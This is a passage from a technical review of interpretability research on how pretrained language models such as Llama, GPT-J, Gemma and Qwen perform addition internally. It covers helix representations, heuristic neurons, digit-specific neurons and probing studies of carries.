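Yudin thinks the difference comes from training. His small network was trained only on modular division for thousands of steps, whereas Llama, trained on text, had little to gain from learning an algorithm for one unusual modulus and much to gain from learning a counting method that many tasks can use. Goodfire's related explanation for the shared module is that a model with a limited number of weights benefits from reusing them. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Yudin nor Goodfire tested them by changing how a model was trained.

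### What is fixed in layer 18 and what depends on other layers

The step that combines two operands into a sum best fits the term "compiled". A small set of weights in one MLP performs most of this step, using the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. These weights operate on whatever numbers they receive instead of storing a separate answer for each question.

The module can do this only because earlier layers turn "August" into a form that works like 8 and attention brings both numbers to the last position. The prompt determines what reaches the module and what later layers do with the result.

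Patching between tasks shows this second kind of dependence most clearly. The same patched content for 14 leads to "14" in a plain sum and to "February" in a months question, so information outside the patched subspace must determine which kind of answer Llama gives. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the later layers make the conversion. The conversion is more than formatting, since it fails for many months questions where Llama has computed the sum correctly.

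A follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, provides further evidence that the circles depend on their surroundings. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about months with offsets of up to 95 and sums of up to 96, and it scored 36.3%. They then added a small set of trainable weights and trained them to move the starting month and the offset closer to their ideal positions on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20 at layer 18, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% when they trained on the answers. Both kinds of training used only sums up to 24.

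Imprecise circles seem to explain only part of Llama's errors. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved circle positions from the trained model into the original, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' states differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training on the circles had therefore also changed other information in the state that the better answers depended on.

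The evidence also covers a narrow range of arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues studied one model, with operands from 1 to 100 in plain sums, and did not test questions that count backwards. Yudin has preliminary evidence of a partial version of the module in Qwen-2.5-7B, where he found strong probes only for periods 2 and 100. These results don't show whether Llama uses the module for 457+346. The six circles could supply the last two digits of the answer, 803, but 703 and 903 have the same positions on all six, so the hundreds digit would have to come from elsewhere.

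## How a pretrained model moves from operands to answer across its layers

Researchers mapped the longer route from operands to answer before anyone found the module in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. They agree more on the route's outline than on what happens where the model combines the operands.

### Tracing operands and results

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They gave it questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" after two solved examples. For each pair of questions with different operands, they copied the output of one MLP or attention stage, at one position, from the first run into the second. If $r$ is the first question's answer, $r'$ the second's, and $P$ and $P^*$ the probabilities before and after the patch, their score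 for the component is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right) - 1.$$

A patch with no effect scores 0. If a patch raises the first answer from 1% to 3% and lowers the second from 60% to 40%, the two ratios are 3 and 1.5 and the score is 1.25.

The score was high in three places: the first MLP at the operand positions, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last position. This suggests that the first layers encode each number at its own position, attention copies the numbers to the end of the prompt, and MLPs there produce the result.

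To distinguish components that carry operands from those that carry only the result, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the test with pairs that have the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Components that carry operands should still have an effect in this test, while those that carry only the result should not. The MLPs around layer 20 lost most of their effect, but attention did not lose most of its effect. Among the MLPs at the last position, layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect when the answers differed, and layers 14 to 18 had the largest effect when the operands differed but the answers were the same.

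Information about the operation takes a similar route. When the researchers kept the numbers but changed "sum" to "product", the effect appeared at the operator's position in early layers and then at the same places at the last position.

The late MLPs also seem to matter for whether a model can do the task. Pythia 2.8B, a smaller open model, reached about 40% accuracy on three-number questions after fine-tuning, and its middle-to-late MLPs showed a large effect at the last position only after that fine-tuning.

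These experiments show where in the network the computation happens, but as *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out, this kind of analysis can't show in detail how a model computes the final token.

### Two layers are enough for the transfer

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how much exchange between positions the route requires. They studied Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, on sums of three numbers from 0 to 100, such as "42+20+15=". They restricted the model in three steps:

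1. In layers 0 to 14, no position may learn the value of a number elsewhere in the prompt.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last position may read from every earlier position, but the others may read only from themselves.
3. In layers 17 to 31, the last position may no longer read from the others either.

Every position also keeps access to the marker at the start of the text, because the model fails without it.

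The first step needs some care, since simply switching off attention would also remove information that has nothing to do with particular values. Mamidanna and colleagues instead let the early layers run normally on many prompts and averaged the results. For the token $x_t$ at position $t$, they replace the state after the first 15 layers with

$$\tilde h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[h_t(x') \mid x'_t = x_t\big],$$

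the average over prompts $x'$ of the same form with the same token at that position. The state at "20" thus becomes the average over prompts in which 20 is the second of three numbers. It no longer contains anything specific to 42, but it can still represent 20 as the middle term of a sum.

With all three restrictions in place, the model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that it had solved before. If the waiting period lasted one layer longer, performance collapsed. The same restrictions worked less evenly on other prompts:

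| Prompt | Full model correct | Share of those still correct when restricted |
|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A−B+C | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A+B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A−B | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| A×B | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| A÷B | 96.6% | 88.7% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| Story about adding cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Addition in Python code | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The low figure for A−B+C may reflect the model's own difficulty with that task. Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 97.7% of these problems right, kept 96.7% of its correct answers under the same restrictions.

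Mamidanna and colleagues also tested whether the unrestricted model depends on layers 15 and 16. They stopped the last position from reading earlier positions in one layer at a time, changing nothing else. Performance dropped sharply on every task when they did this in layer 15, and doing it in layer 16 affected all but two tasks.

The model needs very few of the attention heads in those two layers. When the researchers removed 59 of the 64 heads from the restricted model, it still reached 95.5% accuracy on three-number sums. One important head in layer 16 attends to the first number, while two in layer 15 attend to the second and third. Using patches on two-number sums, Baeumel and colleagues also found that the second operand reaches the last position in layer 15 of this model and the first operand in layer 16. The agreement is reassuring because the methods are quite different.

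To add three numbers, the model doesn't need to compute 42+20 at the position of "20" and pass 62 along. It could in principle do this, since both numbers are available there, but it performs almost perfectly even when that position never receives 42. It may still add two of the numbers first at the last position, which this experiment doesn't test.

The first 15 layers have to process the numbers and the form of the problem, but they don't have to combine the values. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler replacements for these layers, including a copy of the original token embeddings, and none preserved any correct answers.

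The short transfer is also partly specific to Llama. The best restricted version of GPT-J had nine waiting layers followed by eight transfer layers, and it kept only 65% of the correct additions. The best version of Pythia-6.9B had nine waiting layers and seven transfer layers, and kept only 62%.

### Why stories and code need more

The failure on stories and Python code could mean that Llama does arithmetic differently there, or that it needs to move more information between positions to work out which numbers to add. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* favours the second explanation. In Llama-3-8B, symbolic sums, word problems and code share a set of late-layer neurons, and removing them harms performance in all three formats.

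The study also tested calculations that the model got right as a word problem or as code but wrong in symbols. Copying about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. However, the copied neurons come from layer 16 onwards and include those that write the answer, so the procedure may only transfer a finished answer. The damage from removing the shared neurons is a better reason to think that the formats differ mainly in how the numbers reach the last position.

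### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models combine the two numbers using a version of the Clock method from small modular-addition networks. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

They describe the state at a number's own position as a *helix*, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods. For a number $a$, they approximate the state as

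$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^\top,\qquad B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. Nine quantities thus stand in for a vector of about 4,000 numbers.

To see whether GPT-J uses this structure, they patched the fitted helix into a prompt with a different first number. At the best layer, this restored 86% of the effect of patching the whole state. Patching only the nine directions in which the states vary most restored 74%, and patching a fitted polynomial with as many terms restored 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

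GPT-J then goes through the stages that Stolfo and colleagues had outlined:

- Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position.
- The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of the sum.
- The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 mainly turn that helix into scores for the answer tokens.

The evidence for the split comes from individual neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effect, about 1% of the total, which are enough to solve 80% of the prompts. They fitted each neuron's input with waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. The neurons rely mostly on separate waves in $a$ and $b$ before layer 19, and mostly on waves in $a+b$ from layer 19 onward. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance.

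The line is too imprecise for a model to add accurately without circles. In GPT-J, it fits the numbers 0 to 99 almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding positions along it gives the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

There is good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix, but it does not establish that the model computes the sum with the Clock algorithm. Clock multiplies the sines and cosines of the two operands, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate this multiplication. Another algorithm, such as Pizza, could also place the sum on a set of circles.

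The account also fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. Its operands lie on a helix, but the helix of the sum explains less of the state at the last position than it does in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's different type of MLP is the reason. The poorer fit may also arise because the four periods are incomplete, since Feucht and colleagues later found circles of period 20 and 50 in this model too.

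### Many neurons with simple patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models and reached a very different conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a *bag of heuristics*, rather than by using a single method.

Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama-3-8B most closely, on all four operations with operands and results up to 1,000. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic. When they plotted how strongly each of these neurons responds to every pair of operands, they found recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24, for instance, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the result leaves a certain remainder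 after division by a particular number, when an operand is even, or when the two operands are equal.

In their example, 226−68 = 158, the neuron for results from 150 to 180 favours 31 candidates. A neuron for results that end in 8 would favour only 158, 168 and 178 among them, and one for results between 130 and 165 would then put 158 ahead. The correct token receives support from all of these neurons, so no single neuron has to compute the answer.

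An automated procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such pattern. It counted a match if the inputs that most activate the neuron overlapped enough with those that fit the pattern. To test these matches, Nikankin and colleagues first set all the neurons matched to one pattern to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. They then used each prompt's operands and correct result to choose which neurons to remove. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns.

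These ablations show that the neurons matter and that their patterns predict which prompts they matter for. The ablations are also consistent with the helix. A neuron tuned to one position on a circle of period 10 responds to results with a particular last digit, so the procedure would label it a remainder heuristic, and removing it would hurt performance on exactly the prompts that the label predicts.

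The labels also vary somewhat with the format of the problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* applied the same classification to the neurons shared by symbols, word problems and code. The assigned types overlapped well above chance, but only 54% of the addition neurons, and 20% to 25% of the neurons for each other operation, received exactly the same types in all three formats.

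On average, prompts that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain its mistakes either. However, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually during training. At each checkpoint that Nikankin and colleagues examined, the heuristic neurons that remained at the end of training already accounted for most of the heuristics' contribution, 79% on average. They found no sign of an earlier, different method, such as the memorisation that preceded grokking in the small networks, though the earliest checkpoint they studied was already good at arithmetic.

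### Units, tens and hundreds

Llama 3 reads a number such as 347 as a single token, so the input doesn't separate its digits, but the model seems to. According to Baeumel and colleagues, Levy and Geva (2024) used probes to recover each decimal digit of a number from a model's internal states, but could not recover its exact value. Baeumel and colleagues asked whether models also calculate digit by digit.

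They ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguish the digit pairs in one column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211, all of which have 7+1 in the units, would rank high for that column. They then copied each column's neurons from one problem into another, as in the hybrid answer 573 described earlier. The table gives the share of problems in which only the intended digit changed:

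| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |

When the patch worked, it was quite selective. In Llama 3 8B, copying the hundreds neurons raised the average probability of the expected hybrid from 0.2% to 46%, while no other combination of digits gained more than about 5 percentage points.

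However, the groups are very large, averaging about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. A neuron can vary with a digit without influencing the answer much, so the ranking probably includes many that contribute little. The success rates are also lowest in the 70-billion-weight model, the only one here well above the usual size range, so larger models may not be organised the same way.

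None of the problems in this table involves a carry, so the columns of each sum are independent, and a patch that changes one digit can't show how the model connects them. Baeumel and colleagues therefore ran a further test on Llama 3 8B, copying the units neurons from 347+415 into 347+231. The units digits of the first problem, 7 and 5, add up to 12. If the copied neurons also transmitted the carry, the answer should change from 578 to 582. The patch favoured 572 much more, so the carry must come from somewhere else.

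Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, is arranged differently. While it produces the hundreds digit, hundreds neurons are present from layer 28 to the end, tens neurons are plentiful only in layers 28 to 31, and there are no units neurons. Baeumel and colleagues think the tens neurons may determine whether a carry will reach the hundreds column. This fits the earlier finding that such models account for only one column beyond the digit they are writing.

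### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model. In Baeumel and colleagues' summary of the result, the model uses two separate pathways, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its units digit.

For 36+59, the last-digit path uses only 6 and 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. If the other path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 fits both. The method gets the tens digit right without carrying a 1 because the estimate already takes the units digits into account. The method fails if the estimate is so far off that the range includes 85 or 105 instead.

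*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division of labour between Fourier features. Those with long periods approximate the size of the answer, and those with short periods determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. Zhou and colleagues attribute the first job mainly to MLPs and the second mainly to attention. In GPT-J, however, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the combining. This may reflect a difference between the models, since Zhou and colleagues mainly analysed a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for addition.

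### Where the accounts agree and where they don't

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. All four accounts include components that track the size of the sum and others that track its last digit:

| Account | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | The line and the circle of period 100 | Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 |
| Heuristics | Neurons for ranges of results | Neurons for remainders |
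| Digit groups | Hundreds and tens neurons | Units neurons |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Approximate path | Last-digit path |

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal notation as a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, and they checked the top-ranked neurons in each group for signs of this. The units group included a neuron that responds to even results, and the hundreds group included one that responds to results from 900 to 999. They present this as a small exploratory check, and it is suggestive at most.

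The layer-18 module shows more clearly that one set of neurons can fit several descriptions. Each neuron responds at regular intervals and would look like a remainder heuristic on its own, but together the neurons add positions on circles. Listing what each neuron responds to can therefore miss an algorithm that depends on the sum of their outputs. This weakens the claim that models use no algorithm, at least for addition in Llama.

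Some differences remain. Rules for equal operands don't follow naturally from a helix, and the fitted waves in GPT-J left about a quarter of the performance unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix did worse than their baseline of nine general directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and found that roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation are important only for that one. A shared method for addition can therefore coexist with more specialised rules for multiplication and division.

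The accounts also make different predictions about carries. Independent digit groups need a separate mechanism to connect the columns, but combining a rough estimate with a last digit doesn't require one. Baeumel and colleagues mostly used problems without carries, which can't be used to distinguish the two accounts.

These studies also haven't gone beyond numbers that fit into one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark used operands up to 99 and found that GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers in a different space from smaller ones. The operands in *All for One* stop at 100, and those in the main experiments by Stolfo and colleagues stop at 300. Nikankin and colleagues and Baeumel and colleagues used operands of up to three digits, while the 36+59 example has two-digit operands. Nikankin and colleagues' range includes sums such as 457+346, which has two carries, but they didn't separate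 problems by their carries. Llama needs several tokens for sums of four or more digits, so all of these accounts are extrapolations there.

### Stages are not columns

A pretrained model gets from operands to answer in sequence, because attention must bring the operands to the last position before an MLP there can add them. This sequence differs from the schoolbook method of working through the columns, which in a single forward pass would complete the units in one layer, the tens in a later one and the hundreds after that.

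Llama 3 8B shows little sign of completing the digits one after another across its layers. Baeumel and colleagues found neurons for all three digit columns throughout layers 15 to 24, and extending their patches to layer 28 made no significant difference. In GPT-J, the MLP outputs from layer 14 to layer 18 gradually come to resemble the helix that represents the whole sum. Several layers seem to improve the same result together rather than each completing one digit.

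GPT-J's mistakes also support this. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the later layers, which raise the scores of numbers at intervals of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score high. If the model were forgetting carries instead, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but the researchers found no significant difference.

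This doesn't rule out a short chain of steps for carries. A network can resolve the carries in 457+346 in parallel, or avoid them with a good enough estimate of the sum's size, but information about the units must still reach the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues showed that the units neurons don't transmit this information, but did not find the mechanism that does.

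## The layer at which the answer can be read

Published figures for the layer at which "the answer appears" in a pretrained model range from just over half of its depth to nearly the end. Some of this spread comes from the phrase itself, which can refer to three events:

- The model forms the sum. The state now determines the answer, and later layers rely on it.
- A probe can read the sum.
- The output layer favours the sum, so the logit lens ranks the correct token first.

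Only an intervention such as a patch can show that the model has formed the sum, because results from probes and the logit lens are correlational. A probe can succeed before the model has added the operands by combining them itself. It can also fail after the model has added them if its formula doesn't fit the way the model stores the result.

### Depths in five models

Two studies used both probes and the logit lens to follow sums through the layers. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) examined sums of two numbers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covered harder sums in Qwen3-4B, usually of three 10-digit numbers, and examined each digit as the model wrote it.

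Two other papers studied Google's Gemma models. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) probed Gemma 2 2B for the first digit of three-digit sums. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) mainly used patches to study Gemma4-12B, which accepts images as well as text. The table also includes the layer-18 module in Llama-3.1-8B for comparison.

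| Study | Model | Layers | Task | Quantity read | Probe succeeds | Logit lens succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Two numbers up to 100 | Sum | 18 (56%), by patching | – |
| Yan | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | Two numbers, three-digit sum | Sum | 19 (59%) | 23–31 (72–97%) |
| Yan | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | Two numbers, three-digit sum | Each digit of the sum | After 28 (88%) | – |
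| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 36 | Three 10-digit numbers | Digit about to be written | 24 (67%) | 30 (83%) |
| Juan and colleagues | Gemma4-12B | 48 | Sums and differences up to 99, small products | Result | About 35 (73%) | – |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 26 | Two three-digit numbers | Hundreds digit | Last 4–5 layers (from about 85%) | – |

Each percentage is the published layer number divided by the number of layers. The percentages can be off by up to four points because the studies number layers differently. Feucht and colleagues call the first layer 0, so their layer 18 is the nineteenth. Wen and colleagues use 0 for the state before the first layer and 36 for the state after the last. Yan's numbering is inconsistent, but the equations also use 0 for the state before the first layer. If Yan's results follow the equations, state 19 is the output of the layer that Feucht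 and colleagues call 18.

The thresholds differ too. Yan counted a quantity as present once a probe reached or came close to 100% accuracy. The entry for Gemma 2 gives the layers where accuracy levelled off at about 92% after a steady rise, and the entries for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 give the layers where it rose sharply. A looser threshold would move some entries to earlier layers. In Llama 3, for instance, accuracy for the sum began to rise slowly at layer 8 and steeply around layer 16.

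Only the first row rests on interventions, so the other depths are correlational. In Llama, the two kinds of evidence still agree well. The model forms the sum in layer 18, a probe can read it at about the same depth, and the output layer favours it at least four layers later. The comparison combines two closely related models and different ranges of numbers, so it can't establish exactly how many layers separate these events.

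### What becomes readable first

Yan describes addition in Llama 3 as a sequence of four stages. The probes read the state at the last position, and the four kinds of information reached their thresholds at these depths:

- By layer 14, a probe could tell whether an expression had the form $a+b$, $b+a$ or $a+a$, where $a$ is the larger number. Yan had trained it on two-digit numbers, and it also worked on four-digit ones.
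- By layer 19, probes could read the sum and whether the units, tens and hundreds columns each produced a carry.
- After layer 28, probes could read each digit of the sum separately.
- Between layers 23 and 31, the logit lens first ranked the correct sum at the top. In 45% of 1,000 problems this happened at layer 30, although Yan's later analysis gives layer 28 as the peak.

The order of the four stages is not entirely clear. For some problems, the output layer already favoured the sum at layer 23, well before the probes for single digits reached their highest accuracy. Llama 3 writes a three-digit sum as one token, so it may produce the sum without separating the digits.

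The sum also becomes readable nine layers before its digits, which is odd. The probes for the sum worked on narrow ranges such as 500 to 509. If each range had its own probe, as Yan's separate results for each range suggest, the probe only had to distinguish ten units digits, so that information was already available at layer 19. The probes for single digits had to work across all three-digit sums, and they had 1,000 problems for training and testing, compared with 400 for each sum in the other experiment. The nine-layer gap may reflect this harder test more than a separate stage in the model.

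The narrow ranges raise another problem because the units digit rises with the sum between 500 and 509 and never wraps round. A linear probe could find the digit by taking a weighted sum of the operands, if the state represents their sizes precisely enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's linear representation of number size was too imprecise for exact addition, so this probably doesn't explain accuracy near 100%.

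The concern is more serious for carries. The units column of 457+346 produces a carry if 7+6 reaches 10, and the tens column produces one if 57+46 reaches 100. Both conditions are thresholds on a weighted sum of the operands' digits, which a linear probe can compute itself. A carry probe may therefore succeed because both operands are represented where it reads, even if the model has not computed the carry.

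The result for expression types illustrates that a probe can read information the model hardly needs. To distinguish $a+b$ from $b+a$, a probe has to detect which operand is larger, and it could do this at the last position by layer 14. But in Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted version of Llama-3-8B, no operand's value reached the last position before layer 15, and the model still solved most of its sums.

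Juan and colleagues probed Gemma 4 for products of a number up to 99 and a single-digit number. The rough size of the product was readable in earlier layers than the exact value, and the correct product was often among a probe's top few candidates before it ranked first. Exact products, sums and differences all became readable around layer 35. The early estimate is weak evidence that the model had computed a partial result, because larger operands usually give larger products, so a probe could estimate the size from the operands even if the model had not multiplied them.

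They also used patches to look for intermediate steps in a multiplication. In 47×6, the units column gives 42, so 4 carries into the tens column, which gives 24+4=28, and the product is 282. Patches that swapped the units total were most effective around layer 36, while those that swapped the tens total had a weaker effect that lasted through more of the later layers. The tens total is not much of an intermediate step, since 28 is just the product without its last digit. The units total is more interesting because its tens digit, 4, is not the tens digit of the answer. The patches therefore give some causal evidence that Gemma 4 uses a column total, at about the depth where the product becomes readable.

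### The gap between probe and logit lens

Qwen3-4B writes one digit per token, starting with the most significant. Wen and colleagues stopped each answer at its first mistake, so every state they examined followed only correct digits. Otherwise, a wrong digit could disturb later ones and affect the depth measurement.

Wen and colleagues compared linear probes with the logit lens at every layer. Up to layer 23, neither identified the next digit much better than guessing. The probes' accuracy jumped at layer 24, to above 90% according to one passage and above 80% according to another. The logit lens remained poor until layer 30, when its accuracy rose sharply to match the probes'. For six layers, a sixth of the model's depth, the hidden state contained information about the digit in a form that the output layer could not use.

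Wen and colleagues also probed for the sum of the digits in the answer digit's column and for the carry coming into that column. Accuracy for the column sum, the carry and the final digit jumped at layer 24, although the carry had been partly readable in some middle layers. If the model first added the column and then included the carry several layers later, the column sum should have become readable before the final digit. When Wen and colleagues probed attention and MLP outputs separately, accuracy for the carry rose most sharply in the attention outputs. This suggests that attention brings in the carry, but the evidence is correlational and they did not identify the components responsible.

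Wen and colleagues interpret layers 24 to 29 as a "latent computation phase" in which the core arithmetic takes place. The gap does not establish this, because a readable digit could be either a finished result that the next six layers only convert into output format or a partial result that the probe completes. Distinguishing the two would require changing the state at layer 24 and checking whether the answer changes accordingly, but Wen and colleagues intervened only at the last layer.

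In Llama 3, the probe succeeds 4 to 12 layers before the logit lens, depending on the problem. Part of this gap may come from how Yan set up the tests. A probe for sums from 500 to 509 has ten possible answers, while the logit lens succeeds only if the right token ranks above every other token in the vocabulary. The gap therefore doesn't directly measure how long the model takes to prepare its output.

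### Why one kind of linear probe fails

Whether the answer is readable also depends on the probe's formula. Sun and colleagues compared four kinds of probe on the same states of Gemma 2 2B, at the equals sign. All were supposed to find the hundreds digit that the model was about to write. Their "linear" probe was a regression with a single direction $w$, whose output they rounded to the nearest whole number:

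$$\hat y = w^\top h + b.$$

Its accuracy stayed low at every layer. Their circular probe instead reads two directions and converts them into an angle,

$$\theta=\operatorname{atan2}(w_1^\top h,\ w_2^\top h),\qquad \hat y=\frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi},$$

so each digit takes up a tenth of a turn. This probe reached about 92% in the last four or five layers.

If the model arranges digits on a circle, that would explain why the regression fails. The regression works only if the digits lie in order along some direction, and digits on a circle can do so over at most half a turn. The sums in the experiment began with the digits 2 to 9, which would span 252°. Along the direction that points to 0, for example, 2 and 8 have the same position.

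The failure is still somewhat surprising. These sums were all below 1000, so the hundreds digit rises with the size of the sum, and a direction that encodes only size should have given the regression a good estimate. Either Gemma 2 has no sufficiently precise direction for size at the equals sign, or the regression could not find it from 560 training examples. Sun and colleagues did not investigate which explanation is correct.

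Logistic regression, the usual linear probe for separate categories, matched the circular probe's accuracy of about 92%. It learns one direction $w_i$ for each digit and chooses the digit with the highest score $w_i^\top h$. When the digits lie on a circle, each $w_i$ can point towards its own digit, so the nearest digit scores highest. The hundreds digit is therefore linearly readable in the sense used throughout this report, even though the probe that Sun and colleagues call linear can't recover it.

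A small neural network with 512 hidden neurons did no better than the circular probe, which uses only two directions. This suggests that a circle captures most of the readable information about the digit. Sun and colleagues also saw a circle when they plotted the states along the directions in which they vary most. The states formed separate clusters arranged in a circle at layer 25, but no clear groups at layer 15. Sun and colleagues did not change the state along these directions, so their results don't show that Gemma 2 uses the circle to choose its answer.

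### Correct digits behind wrong answers

A probe can sometimes read the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. Gemma 2 2B got only about 1% of nearly 320,000 three-digit sums wrong, and all but one of these errors affected the hundreds digit. Sun and colleagues used such errors to build a set of 800 problems balanced between right and wrong answers. In the late layers, their probes identified the correct hundreds digit and the digit the model was about to write, each with over 90% accuracy. A probe that just reproduced the model's choice would have found the correct digit about half the time.

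The probes are unlikely to have computed the sum from the operands alone. As Sun and colleagues point out, probes at layer 5 could already recover the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not find the sum. Probes at later layers could still have completed a partial result, and the researchers think that the probes refine "partial, noisy information" rather than read a clean copy of the answer.

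The probes compared the correct digit with the model's choice and correctly classified over 90% of cases as right or wrong. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on additions within written solutions to word problems. But when Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the steps a detector had flagged, it corrected at most 11.8% of its mistakes.

Wen and colleagues propose an explanation for errors of this kind in Qwen3-4B. They define a column's *carry potential* as the sum of everything to its right, divided by the column's place value. For the hundreds column of 457+346, this is (57+46)/100=1.03, and for 457+342 it is 0.99. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1 in the first sum and 0 in the second. If $t_i$ is the total of the digits in column $i$, counted from 0 at the right, the potential is

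$$\Phi_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\frac{t_{i-j}}{10^j}.$$

They suggest that the model estimates this number with some random noise and then rounds it down. Mistakes should therefore be common just above and just below whole numbers and rare in between. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of the potential, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $Q(z)$ the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, the error rate is

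$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

The errors of Qwen3-4B followed this curve fairly closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and a noise level $\sigma$ of about 0.05. At that level, the formula predicts an error rate of 27% for a potential of 1.03, 42% for 0.99 and practically zero for 1.5. The estimated noise rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At the most closely studied position, 93% of the wrong digits were off by exactly 1, as expected from a carry error.

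A model that uses only the nearest columns to the right would also make most of its mistakes near whole numbers, so the curve doesn't establish that the model calculates a continuous potential. A change of 1 in the adjacent column moves the potential by 0.1, twice the estimated noise. The same change one column further away moves it by only 0.01, which the noise would usually hide. The result therefore fits well with the short lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues conjectured for single-digit models.

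The causal test by Wen and colleagues is consistent with their account. In the last layer, they moved the state along the direction from the average for "4, with a carry of 1" to the average for "5, with a carry of 2". In their example, a small shift changed wrong answers to the neighbouring digit, while correct answers needed a larger shift. This shows that the states behind the wrong answers lay close to the boundary between two digits. The test does not show where the carry error arose, because it changed the state in the last layer, when the model was about to write the digit.

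They also used two probes to correct the output, one reading the column total and the other the carry potential. When the model's digit didn't fit the two readings, they replaced it, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a separate comparison, supplying the true carry instead of reading it gave 96.0%, while supplying the true column total gave only 90.5%. The carry probe is therefore the weaker of the two. Wen and colleagues call the corrections causal evidence, but the procedure overrides the output without changing the model's internal computation. It shows that useful information is readable, which is a correlational result.

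### A number held in reserve

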